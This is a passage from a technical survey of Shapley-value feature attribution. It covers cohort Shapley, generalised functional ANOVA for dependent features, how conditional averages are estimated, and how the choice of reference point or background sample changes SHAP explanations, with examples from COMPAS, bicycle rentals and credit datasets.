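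No attribution rule can satisfy both sides in this example. Suppose a rule gives zero to ignored features, gives equal attributions to models that agree on every possible input, and makes the attributions add up to the response minus its average. The models x₁ and x₂ agree on every possible input, so their attributions must be equal. Since x₁ ignores feature 2 and x₂ ignores feature 1, both features must get zero. But the attributions must add up to 1/2. Every rule therefore violates at least one of the three requirements, and marginal and conditional averaging violate different ones.

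### Cohort Shapley

Conditional averaging has its own difficulty in practice because few rows match the case exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case that shares no feature value with any other row, as often happens with continuous measurements. Once any feature is known, the only matching row is the case itself. The first feature to become known therefore gets the whole difference between the case's output and the average output. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. In their linear model of diabetes, such noise would give sex and body mass index identical attributions.

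Mase and colleagues avoid both this problem and impossible inputs with a method called cohort Shapley, which replaces exact matches with similar rows:

1. For each feature, decide which values count as similar to the case's value. For a yes-or-no feature, this means the same answer. For a number, it can mean lying within a fixed distance or in the same band.
2. For a set S of known features, collect all the observed rows that are similar to the case on every feature in S. This group is the cohort.
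3. Let v(S) be the average of the model's responses over the cohort. If no features are known, the cohort is the whole dataset.
4. Compute Shapley values from v. A feature gets a large attribution if narrowing the cohort by that feature changes its average a lot.

The cohort is never empty, because it always contains the case. If temperatures within 0.1 of the case's count as similar, the cohort for either thermometer consists of the readings from 0.9 to 1, which average 0.95. Each thermometer gets 0.225, for a total of 0.45. This is less than the actual difference of 0.5 because the method explains the average of the narrowest cohort, not the response for the case. A narrower band would reduce the shortfall but leave fewer rows in each cohort. Mase and colleagues recommend a modest number of bands and cite studies of related problems that found little benefit beyond five or ten.

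They illustrate the method with three yes-or-no features, where the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven are equally common. The model x₁x₂(1 − x₃) returns 1 for the missing combination and 0 for the other seven. For the case (0, 0, 0), cohort Shapley gives all three features zero. Marginal averaging over the same seven rows would give the third feature 1/21 and the other two −1/42 each, because it includes the model's response to the missing combination. For the model x₁ − 2x₂, which ignores the third feature, cohort Shapley gives attributions of about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The third feature gets a small attribution because the missing combination makes it slightly informative about the other two.

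The method needs only a list of rows and predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, without access to the tool. Race was not one of the tool's inputs. Using records of 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, they applied cohort Shapley to the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction. The average attribution to race was 0.054 for White defendants and −0.036 for Black defendants. White defendants thus reoffended more often than predicted, and Black defendants less often.

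These averages are almost the same as the two groups' average prediction errors, 0.054 and −0.035, which anyone can compute without Shapley values. The method adds an estimate for each defendant. Mase and colleagues think the data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS.

The original TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, also avoids hybrid inputs. It averages over the training rows in all the leaves that the known features do not rule out. If a large tree splits only on the first thermometer, TreeSHAP would give that thermometer all the credit, because the second reading rules out no leaves. If the tree splits only on the second thermometer, the second would get all the credit, even though both trees make the same predictions for every real row. So avoiding hybrid inputs does not by itself remove the arbitrariness.

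### Decompositions for dependent features

The usual ANOVA formulas no longer isolate interactions when the averages are conditional and the features are dependent. For example, they gave an interaction of −1/2 for the thermometer model, which uses only one feature.

The generalised functional ANOVA uses a different rule, hierarchical orthogonality. The effect of a set of features, multiplied by any function of only some of those features, must average to zero over the data. An interaction of income and savings therefore contains nothing that a function of income alone or savings alone could explain. The main effects of income and savings may still be correlated with each other, which the classical ANOVA does not allow.

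For continuous features on a bounded range, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* constructs such effects from explicit building blocks:

1. Rescale every feature to run from −1 to 1. The joint density must stay between two positive limits.
2. Take the Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves. Apart from the constant one, each of them averages to zero when every point on the range has equal weight.
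3. For a set S of features, multiply one non-constant polynomial in each of them, then divide by the density of those features, p_S.
4. Write the model as a weighted sum of these building blocks. There is exactly one way to do so.
5. Add up the terms that belong to the same set of features. The sum is the effect of that set.

The division in step 3 produces the orthogonality. To average a building block over the data, we multiply it by p_S and integrate. The two densities cancel, leaving an integral of polynomials under Lebesgue measure. If we first multiply the block by a function of fewer features, at least one polynomial in a left-out feature remains, and its integral is zero.

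For example, let two features have the density ¼(1 + ρx₁x₂), where ρ controls their dependence. The product x₁x₂ averages ρ/9 over the data, so it includes a constant component and is not a pure interaction. Dividing it by the density gives 4x₁x₂/(1 + ρx₁x₂), which averages to zero over the data, even when multiplied by any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone.

If the features are independent, the densities factor, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* proves that the construction gives the classical ANOVA effects. Dividing each interaction equally among its features then gives the usual SHAP values. With dependent features, the effects still assign nothing to a feature the model ignores, provided that every combination of values can occur. For example, if the two thermometers had small independent errors that kept the density positive everywhere, f = x₁ would consist of a constant and a main effect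 of the first thermometer, because this decomposition satisfies the rule and no other does. The generalised ANOVA can therefore weight errors by the data without crediting ignored features. With perfect thermometers, some combinations of values cannot occur, so the method does not contradict the result that the three requirements are incompatible.

In practice, the authors estimate the densities from a sample and fit the weights by least squares to the model's responses on rows of the dataset, keeping only main effects and pairwise interactions. On six datasets, this reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the responses of every model they tested. They have not yet analysed the estimator's statistical error. Errors will probably be largest where data are scarce, because the method divides by an estimated density.

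*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers features whose values are categories. Instead of a polynomial, Ferrere and colleagues use a function that is 1 for one chosen category, −1 for the feature's last category and 0 for the rest. They multiply these functions across the features in a set and divide by the probability of the observed combination. The weights of these building blocks solve a system of linear equations, which has exactly one solution if every combination of categories occurs. With independent features, that solution is again the classical ANOVA. They checked this on two datasets where all combinations are equally common, and their Shapley values were close to those from KernelSHAP.

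Most real datasets contain only a fraction of the possible combinations, so there are more building blocks than the data can distinguish. Ferrere and colleagues go through the blocks in order, starting with the constant and single features, and keep a block only if it adds something new on the observed rows. If two yes-or-no features are identical, they keep whichever comes first and drop the other. If feature 1 comes first, it gets all the credit, even when the model is f = x₂. In one of their tests, the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, with x₃ always equal to x₂. The procedure dropped x₃, although the formula uses it. They describe this as a choice the data cannot determine.

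Missing combinations can also break orthogonality. Ferrere and colleagues state their theorem without requiring every combination to occur, but one of their own examples has only the rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If these are equally common, the building block for the pair takes the values 3, −3 and −3, which average −1, so it is not orthogonal to a constant. The decomposition is still valid because the procedure leaves this block out.

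Main effects describe some models much better than others. For a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, main effects alone reproduced the model's responses almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. For poker hands, where the value of a card depends on the others, they explained 0.3% of the variance.

### Estimating conditional averages

Ordinary conditional averaging requires an estimate of v(S) for every set of features. Monte Carlo methods, one of two approaches that Olsen and Christensen distinguish, learn the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, generate values from it and average the model's outputs over the resulting inputs. These inputs are realistic only if the learned distribution is accurate.

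Regression methods estimate the conditional average without modeling the distribution. This average is the best prediction of f(X) from the known features, as measured by squared error. For each set S, one can therefore train a second model to predict the original model's outputs at real rows from the features in S alone. This requires no hybrid inputs, but ten features require 1,022 such models, one for every set except the empty and the full one. A single model can handle all the sets instead, but it is usually less accurate.

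Tabular foundation models greatly reduce the computation needed for separate regressions. TabPFN, which Olsen and Christensen tested, is a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a table of examples together with new cases and returns predictions in one pass, without further training. For each set S, one gives it the relevant columns.

In a simulation with eight normally distributed features and known true Shapley values, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assume a normal distribution did even better, but their assumption was true in this case, and they did notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution.

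The true values of v(S) are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the mean squared difference between the model's response and the estimate of v(S). Even a perfect estimate would leave some error, because the known features do not fully determine the response. The score is therefore useful only for comparing methods on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Drawing unknown features independently of known ones | Best method without TabPFN | Best TabPFN result |
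|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The abalone features are body measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, and for them the marginal average approximates the conditional average very poorly. This matters for the original justification of SHAP's software, which computed marginal averages as a substitute for conditional ones. Someone who wants marginal averages for Janzing's reasons can ignore the error, because they are not trying to estimate conditional averages.

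Olsen and Christensen conclude that TabPFN is usually the best method and otherwise only marginally worse. In the wine results, however, its lowest error is about 80% higher than that of separate random forests, and some versions of TabPFN did no better than ignoring the dependence. The model being explained was also a random forest, whose outputs change in jumps. For such models, the researchers recommend a regression method similar to the model being explained.

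Speed is the clearer advantage. On the abalone data with all eight features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method roughly 12 hours, although TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU. The amount of computation still doubles with each added feature if one computes all the feature sets. The Adult data's 14 features give 16,384 sets, and the fastest TabPFN run to reach the lowest error of 0.029 took almost 11 hours to explain 162 cases.

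Mase and colleagues object to using a second black box to explain the first. They would rather have a user choose the bands for cohort Shapley, because anyone can inspect and dispute a band, whereas the errors of a neural network that estimates conditional averages are hard to see.

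## What is lost when a distribution replaces the single point?

When a distribution replaces the single reference point, an average output replaces the reference output f(r), and often no input produces that average. Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1. Its output is always 1 or −1, but if all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0. An explanation of the output at (1, 1) then accounts for a rise from 0 to 1, even though no input produces 0.

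*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research finding that people explain an event to each other by contrasting it with one that did not happen, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" With a single reference point, Q is a particular input. A declined applicant can look at the record of the successful applicant used for comparison and object that it is a poor match, but an average over a distribution has no such record to examine.

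Finding an input whose output equals the average does not help, because several inputs can have that output and give different Shapley values. If the features could take any value from −1 to 1, the model would return 0 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The Shapley values for the case (1, 1) would be ½ and ½ against (0, 0), 1 and 0 against (0, 1), and 0 and 1 against (1, 0).

Any distribution with more than one point has this drawback, whether or not it comes from data. But a distribution also lets us ask why a case is unusual, whereas comparison with one other case can't show that it is. Janzing and colleagues recommend comparing with the expected output to understand outliers, whose outputs deviate strongly from the average.

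### References that disagree

The same model illustrates how much information a mean can leave out. These are its Shapley values for the case (1, 1) against each of the four combinations.

| Reference point | f(r) | f(x) − f(r) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

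The averaged explanation gives each feature ½, which matches none of the four single-reference explanations. Two references each give all the credit to one feature, and the other two give no credit to either, for different reasons. The reference (1, 1) is the case itself, so there is nothing to explain. With the reference (−1, −1), changing one answer turns the output from 1 to −1, and changing the other turns it back. Each feature has a main effect of −2, and its half of the interaction of 4 cancels this.

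Effects with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged over references. The main effect of feature 1 is 0, 0, 2 and −2 against the four references, in table order, so its average is 0. A method that measures only the effect of including a feature alone would show no effect for feature 1.

### Showing the spread

Merrick and Taly (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, found cancellation of this kind in real data. They trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on five features and explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 pm on a day in May 2012. The average prediction was 151. Averaged over the references, the attributions were 47 rentals for temperature, 7 for humidity and only 3 for the hour of the day. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in over 60% of the comparisons with single references.

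They propose a procedure in three steps, called formulate, approximate, explain:

1. Formulate a question that determines the references. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, for example, compare it with the essays that received an A−, the next grade up.
2. Draw a sample of these references and compute or estimate the Shapley values against each one.
3. Summarise the resulting set of explanations, and check that the mean represents it well before relying on the mean. Merrick and Taly recommend at least plotting the attributions and reporting their variance or interquartile range.

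For the third step, they also tried k-means clustering, which here groups references that yield similar attributions. The bicycle model gave five groups.

| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |

The time of day adds 140 to the prediction when compared with quiet hours, which average 28 rentals, and subtracts 247 when compared with busy hours, which average 375. Both make sense for 9 pm, but the overall mean, 3, conveys neither. However, Merrick and Taly chose the number of groups arbitrarily. They observed that more groups gave a more precise but less concise summary. A single group reproduces the overall mean, while one group per reference gives thousands of explanations.

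An averaged Shapley value is the mean of the single-reference values, so one can also compute an ordinary confidence interval for it. With 100 random references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. These intervals show how precisely we know the mean, and they narrow as we add references even though the spread between references does not. The first interval implies that the single-reference values have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so a reader who sees only a narrow interval around 3 could be misled about how much they vary.

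The choice of question in the first step can matter as much as the summary. Merrick and Taly explained why a loan model gave a rejected applicant a default score of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, whose average default score was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, the same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, which together make up nearly a third of the 0.23 gap. The number of recently opened accounts received the largest attribution in both comparisons.

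More recent methods also select their references. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined applicant with 50 real applicants whose scores lie in a passing band. *IG2* (2024), a variant of integrated gradients, draws reference images from categories that contrast with the image it explains. Selecting references has its own drawback, since references with related labels gave more concentrated but less complete attributions.

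*GRANITE* (2026) divides the input space into regions where features interact little or depend little on each other, so that different explanation methods agree within a region. For example, in a region where x₂ = 1, the product x₁x₂ equals x₁, so there is no interaction to divide between the two features.

Conditional averaging draws from a different distribution for every set of known features, so its Shapley values cannot be broken down into an average over one set of single-reference explanations. Merrick and Taly leave it out of their framework, partly because it can credit features that the model does not use.

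### Summaries that survive averaging

Main effects, interactions, Shapley values and partial dependence curves survive averaging, because they only add and subtract model responses or multiply them by constants.

The average of the absolute Shapley values can differ from the absolute value of their average. Against the four earlier applicants, the loan applicant's income has Shapley values of 42, 45, 37.5 and −12, and savings have 10, 5, 11 and −8.5. The averages are 28.1 for income and 4.4 for savings, but they become 34.1 and 8.6 if we drop the minus signs first. Income then counts for about four times as much as savings instead of more than six times.

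The same happens with squared quantities such as variance. For x₁x₂ with uniform features, the interaction has a variance of 7/144 whichever corner of the unit square is the reference point, but the average of the four interactions has a variance of only 1/144. Averaging the variances from anchored decompositions therefore does not give Sobol' indices.

Averaging also loses the feature rankings from the individual comparisons. In the bicycle model, the hour ranks first in most comparisons but third in the mean. Someone who wants to know which feature usually matters most should rank the features for each reference and count how often each one comes first.

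### Fewer zeros and more model calls

A feature gets zero attribution if it has the same value in the case being explained and in the reference. An applicant who differs from a single reference in two of ten features therefore gets at most two nonzero attributions. With a background sample, a feature is guaranteed zero only if every row shares the applicant's value, so all ten attributions may be nonzero. The extra nonzero attributions can be useful, because a black object gets zero attribution when the only reference is a black image.

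Replacing a reference point with a distribution can also split one interaction into many smaller effects if the distribution is centered elsewhere. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the reference point (0, 0, 0) gives a single nonzero effect, a three-way interaction of 1. Under the uniform measure on the unit cube, all eight effects, including the constant, equal 1/8. The change in location causes this split, not the averaging, since a single reference point at the cube's midpoint gives the same eight effects. If each feature is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, the distribution is centered at (0, 0, 0) and the three-way interaction is again the only nonzero effect.

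Dependence between features adds terms that come from the data. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal. The table shows the Shapley values for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 when the correlation is 0.8.

| Reference measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirac at (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal averaging | 1.6 | −0.4 |
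| Conditional averaging | 4 | −2.8 |

Feature 2 has its average value and contributes nothing to the formula at this input, but conditional averaging assigns it −2.8. This is because a value of 2 for feature 1 makes us expect a high value for feature 2, and the actual value of 0 is lower than expected. Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a different value function, which accounts for the dependence differently and assigns 2 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. For this model, these match the Shapley values against the reference point (0, 0). They conclude that the choice of value function matters more than the rule for dividing it, since no rule can repair a poorly chosen value function.

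The number of model evaluations grows in proportion to the number of references. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* sorts the features into six blocks, so each reference needs 2⁶ = 64 evaluations. With 50 references, explaining one declined applicant takes 3,200 evaluations.

### One model in two populations

When the references come from data, the explanation depends on who is in the data. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are men and good lifters. In the applicant pool, 90% are men and half are good lifters, all of them men. For a man who lifts well, marginal averaging gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model treats the two conditions the same. Being male gets little credit because most of the pool is male.

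If women made up 1% of this pool instead of 10%, being male would get only 0.005, even though the model would still reject every woman. An auditor who relied on this number would see less evidence of discrimination in the company with fewer female applicants. If the reference is a single woman who lifts well, being male gets 1 and lifting gets 0, whatever the pool looks like. Uniform averaging gives both features 0.375 in every pool, so this loss comes from using data rather than from averaging.

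Janzing and colleagues accept that attributions depend on the population. They argue that in a model that adds two features, the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from its own mean. This works well for explaining why a case differs from the rest of its population, but it doesn't tell the auditor what the model does with an applicant's sex. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats the background distribution as part of the quantity to be estimated, so two companies that get different attributions from the same model have measured different quantities.

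A change in the model's scale can also change the references. The passing band in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* has a fixed width in calibrated log odds, so recalibrating the scores can move applicants in or out of it, even if everyone keeps the same rank.

### Misattributed differences between populations

Dependence on the population causes a further problem when the populations are what we want to compare. Suppose that two hospitals, H and K, have different mortality rates. Either their patients differ, or similar patients fare differently. Economists separate these possibilities with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which assumes that outcomes depend linearly on the features. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, extend it to nonlinear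 models:

1. Fit a model of the outcome for each hospital.
2. Split each model into main effects and interactions, using that hospital's own patients as the reference distribution.
3. Replace H's effects with K's one at a time, and average each change over H's patients. This gives the part due to different outcomes for similar patients, broken down by feature.
4. Replace H's patients with K's, one feature at a time. This gives the part due to the patients.

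Quintero and colleagues show that changes in step 3 can be nonzero even when both hospitals have the same outcome model, though they should all be zero. In their example, the outcome at both hospitals is x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent. x₁ averages 0 at H and 2 at K, and x₂ averages 0 at both. In the ANOVA decomposition, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ at H but x₁ − 2 at K, because a main effect must average to zero over the reference patients. Replacing H's main effect with K's changes the result by −2. If the outcome is a mortality risk, an official would conclude that K handles feature 1 better, although the hospitals get identical results with identical patients.

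The total is still correct, because the constant term, which is 0 at H and 2 at K, contributes +2 in step 3 and cancels the −2. Step 4 then correctly attributes the whole difference of 2 to the patients. The same cancellation occurs whenever the two outcome models are identical, because the effects add up to the same model in both hospitals. The error is therefore in the breakdown by feature, which was the reason for using the method.

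The fault also occurs beyond this example. For additive models with independent features, Quintero and colleagues prove that the ANOVA decomposition is correct only if each feature's term has the same average in both populations. They also prove, under a technical condition, that for any two different populations the ANOVA decomposition gets at least one model wrong. They find the same fault in accumulated local effects, a method that averages a model's slopes over the data and adds them up. For categorical features and decompositions that vary smoothly with the distribution, they prove that only a decomposition that ignores the distribution avoids the fault for every pair of populations. They conjecture the same for continuous features.

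The uniform measure meets this condition, and so does a fixed reference point if both hospitals use the same one. With the point (0, 0), the main effect of feature 1 is x₁ at both hospitals, and the change in step 3 is zero. Pooling both hospitals' patients into one background sample would also make the change zero when the outcome models are identical, but the effects would then depend on the mix of patients. Quintero and colleagues point out that an average that ignores the distribution may include a model's nonsensical outputs far from any data, and they leave this conflict unresolved.

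### When a feature looks unused

SHAP explains single cases, but many scientists also use it to decide which features to drop from a model. They average the absolute values of each feature's attributions over the data and discard the features with the smallest averages. Without the absolute values, every feature's average would be zero if cases and references came from the same data, because exchanging the case and the reference reverses the sign of every Baseline Shapley value.

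Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even the average absolute SHAP value can be zero for a feature that the model depends on. In their example, the data form a ring and a linear program sets the model's outputs. A smaller example works the same way. Let feature 1 take the values 0, 1 and 2 and feature 2 take the values 0 and 1, with only four of the six combinations occurring, equally often. The Shapley values use marginal averaging over these four.

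| Combination | Occurs in the data | Model output | Shapley value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | no | 0 | −4 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | yes | 8 | 0 |

The model's output depends on feature 1, since it is 8 for (0, 0) and 6 for (1, 0). But feature 1 gets an attribution of zero for every row of the data. For the case (0, 0), feature 1's attributions against the four real rows are 0, 2, −2 and 0, which cancel. The −2 comes from a hybrid input, (0, 1), that never occurs in the data.

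Single references would have exposed the feature. When two real rows differ only in feature 1, a comparison between them gives that feature the entire difference in output. If Baseline Shapley values are zero for every pair of real rows, one can therefore discard the feature without changing any output on real data. (In a sample with continuous features, few pairs differ in only one feature, so this check is hard to carry out directly.)

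Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a remedy that keeps the averaging. They consider every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together, and prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero at all of them exactly when the model ignores the feature there. The proof splits the Shapley value into A − B, where B collects the averages with feature i unknown and so never depends on it. If A − B is zero everywhere, A equals B and does not depend on feature i either. The hard part is showing that the operation that turns the model into A is invertible and that its inverse also preserves independence from feature i, so the model itself does not depend on feature i.

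In practice, one shuffles each column of the data separately, then computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using those same rows as the background sample. In the example, the average absolute Shapley value of feature 1 rises from 0 to 1.5.

For values that are small but not zero, the guarantee is weaker. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function without that feature reproduces the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. But a constant prediction of ½ has a mean squared error of at most ¼. With 10 features, the bound improves on this only if ε is below 0.0025, and with 100 features only if it is below 0.000025. The error is averaged over shuffled data, so it can be larger on real rows. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for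 KernelSHAP regardless of how well it approximates the true Shapley values.

The test can also retain features that aren't needed on real data. If a model returns 11x₁ − 10x₂ and the two features are always equal, either one is enough to determine the output, but both matter on shuffled data. The test also relies on the model's responses to impossible inputs, which critics of marginal averaging distrust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to find out when the common practice of discarding features with SHAP is sound. They don't recommend it as a first choice, because better methods exist.

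### What the single point never had

A single reference may be odd, like the richest earlier applicant, against whom the loan applicant's income gets −12 points. Averaging over many references limits the effect of any one of them. If scores run from 0 to 100, a Shapley value against one reference lies between −100 and 100, so replacing one row in a sample of n changes the average by at most 200/n. This limit is 50 points with four rows and 0.2 with a thousand. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which deals with changes in measured quantities over time, recommends averaging for this reason when a single reference point is noisy or arbitrary. Someone investigating a sudden change can then compare it with many normal time steps instead of one that may also have been abnormal.

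Any spread-out distribution offers this protection, but only the data can show how a case differs from typical cases. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. When they averaged over a uniform distribution, the person's capital gain of zero received an attribution of −0.79, and no other feature received more than 0.04 in magnitude. More than 90% of the people in the dataset also had no capital gain, but uniform sampling almost never produces a value of exactly zero. When they averaged over the data instead, capital gain received only −0.03, and marital status received the largest attribution, −0.10.

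## How far do explanations move when the reference changes?

Most people who use SHAP on tabular data take their reference from the data and never compare it with a uniform distribution. But they represent the data with a small background sample, and another sample of the same size gives different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures this difference for five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, trained on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes. The researchers explained each test case five times with the same trained model, each time with a new background sample of 100 rows, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. They then compared all ten pairs of explanations for each case.

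### Drawing the background sample again

The result depends on how one measures agreement. One measure is the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions. For comparison, the researchers calculated the typical distance between two lists when a fixed total is divided at random. In their test of sample sizes, fewer than 0.21% of pairs were farther apart than this in any setting with 100 or more rows.

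The top three features changed much more often. This table gives the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

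On the fourth dataset, ACS Income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. Small changes reorder features whose attributions are close together, even when the model is confident. In German Credit, the model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. Savings status received between 0.028 and 0.065 and ranked anywhere from first to fourth. The number of existing credits had a median attribution of 0.004 but reached 0.084 in one run, and its rank varied from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

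These differences are sampling error, because every sample approximates the same data distribution. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so 16 times as many rows should cut it to a quarter. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to almost zero with all 313 training rows. Yuan and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that explanations became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

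On German Credit, KernelSHAP's sampling adds a second source of error, because it evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of the 16 features. For datasets with ten features or fewer, that budget covered every set. Even with all 790 German Credit training rows in the background, the neural networks' top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs.

Retraining the model with a new random seed also changes the explanations. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed them more than drawing new background rows did, while on the two large ones, new rows changed them more. A lender with few records would therefore gain less from a larger background sample than these percentages suggest.

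Conditional averaging also relies on estimates, so it does not remove the error. On the Diabetes dataset, pairs of repeated conditional Shapley estimates for the FT-Transformer agreed on the top three features 85.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for marginal averaging with 100 rows. The conditional method used all 313 training rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

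### Replacing rows with cluster centres

A larger sample takes more computation. Explaining the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit with a sample of 100 rows and 1,024 sets of features means evaluating about 920 million hybrid inputs, and one such run took about 24 hours on a GPU. Using all 36,000 training rows would multiply the number of inputs by 360. Many users therefore compress the data with K-means, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its group.

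K-means with two groups puts the three poorer of the four earlier loan applicants in one group and the richest in the other. The poorer group has a mean income of 0.23 and mean savings of 0.27. SHAP's K-means method rounds each mean to the nearest value in the data, which gives a centre of (0.2, 0.2) with a weight of three quarters. The Shapley values are 28.5 for income and 5.38 for savings, compared with 28.13 and 4.38 for the full sample. Repeating the calculation with these groups gives the same figures each time, so it doesn't bring them any closer to the full-sample values.

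Compression causes larger errors when a model's response jumps. Suppose a model gives 100 points to anyone with an income above 0.25 and 0 to everyone else. Two of the four applicants score 100, so the average response is 50. The centre of the poorer group has an income of 0.2 and scores 0, although one of the group's three members scores 100. The compressed average is therefore 25.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares each explanation with one that uses the full training data as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distances across the models ranged from 0.026 to 0.051 with a K-means background and from 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random rows. The tree gives the clearest comparison because some of the neural networks returned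 slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs.

K-means also varied much less from run to run than random rows did. Someone who checks an explanation only by repeating it would therefore choose K-means, even though it was the method furthest from the full-data result. Repeating the clustering cannot reveal this difference, which arises because the K-means centres define a different reference measure.

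In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues proposed another kind of compression, called compress then explain (CTE). It selects real rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. It does this with kernel thinning, which measures resemblance by comparing the averages of many smooth functions over the chosen rows with their averages over all rows. CTE aims to estimate the same quantity as random sampling with fewer rows.

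*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* independently tested CTE and found modest, uneven gains. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, CTE reduced the share of pairs with a different first feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but on German Credit and Diabetes this share rose slightly. Distances from the full-data explanation were about the same as with random rows. For the decision tree, CTE got the top three features wrong in 16% of comparisons, more often than random rows did. This may be partly because a tree's response jumps, and rows that preserve the averages of smooth functions need not preserve those of functions with jumps.

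All these methods are meant to represent the data honestly. But a background sample chosen in bad faith can mislead an auditor, even if every row in it is real.

### Eight references in one study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues changed the measure itself, comparing eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets, including real card payments, with two kinds of model. They trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values for each version, so that every version had the same computing budget. Then 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They completed 3,735 case reviews, some with an explanation and some without.

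In the table, the deletion score measures how slowly a model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed, so lower is better. The other two columns are odds ratios, for clarity relative to the average explanation and for confidence relative to having no explanation. A ratio of 1.5 turns even odds into odds of three to two.

| Source of the unknown values | Deletion score | Clarity | Confidence |
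|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Whole rows (marginal) | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Rows similar to the case (conditional) | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual inputs | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The Dirac measures at zero and at the mean are almost at opposite ends of the deletion column and differ by a factor of two in clarity. So where a reference point is placed can matter as much as whether the reference is a point or a distribution. The numerical features kept their original scales, so a reference of zero can mean an applicant aged 0, which may be why people found these explanations confusing. The two kinds of marginal averaging ranked features similarly, but the rankings for the zero reference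 did not match those of the versions based on data.

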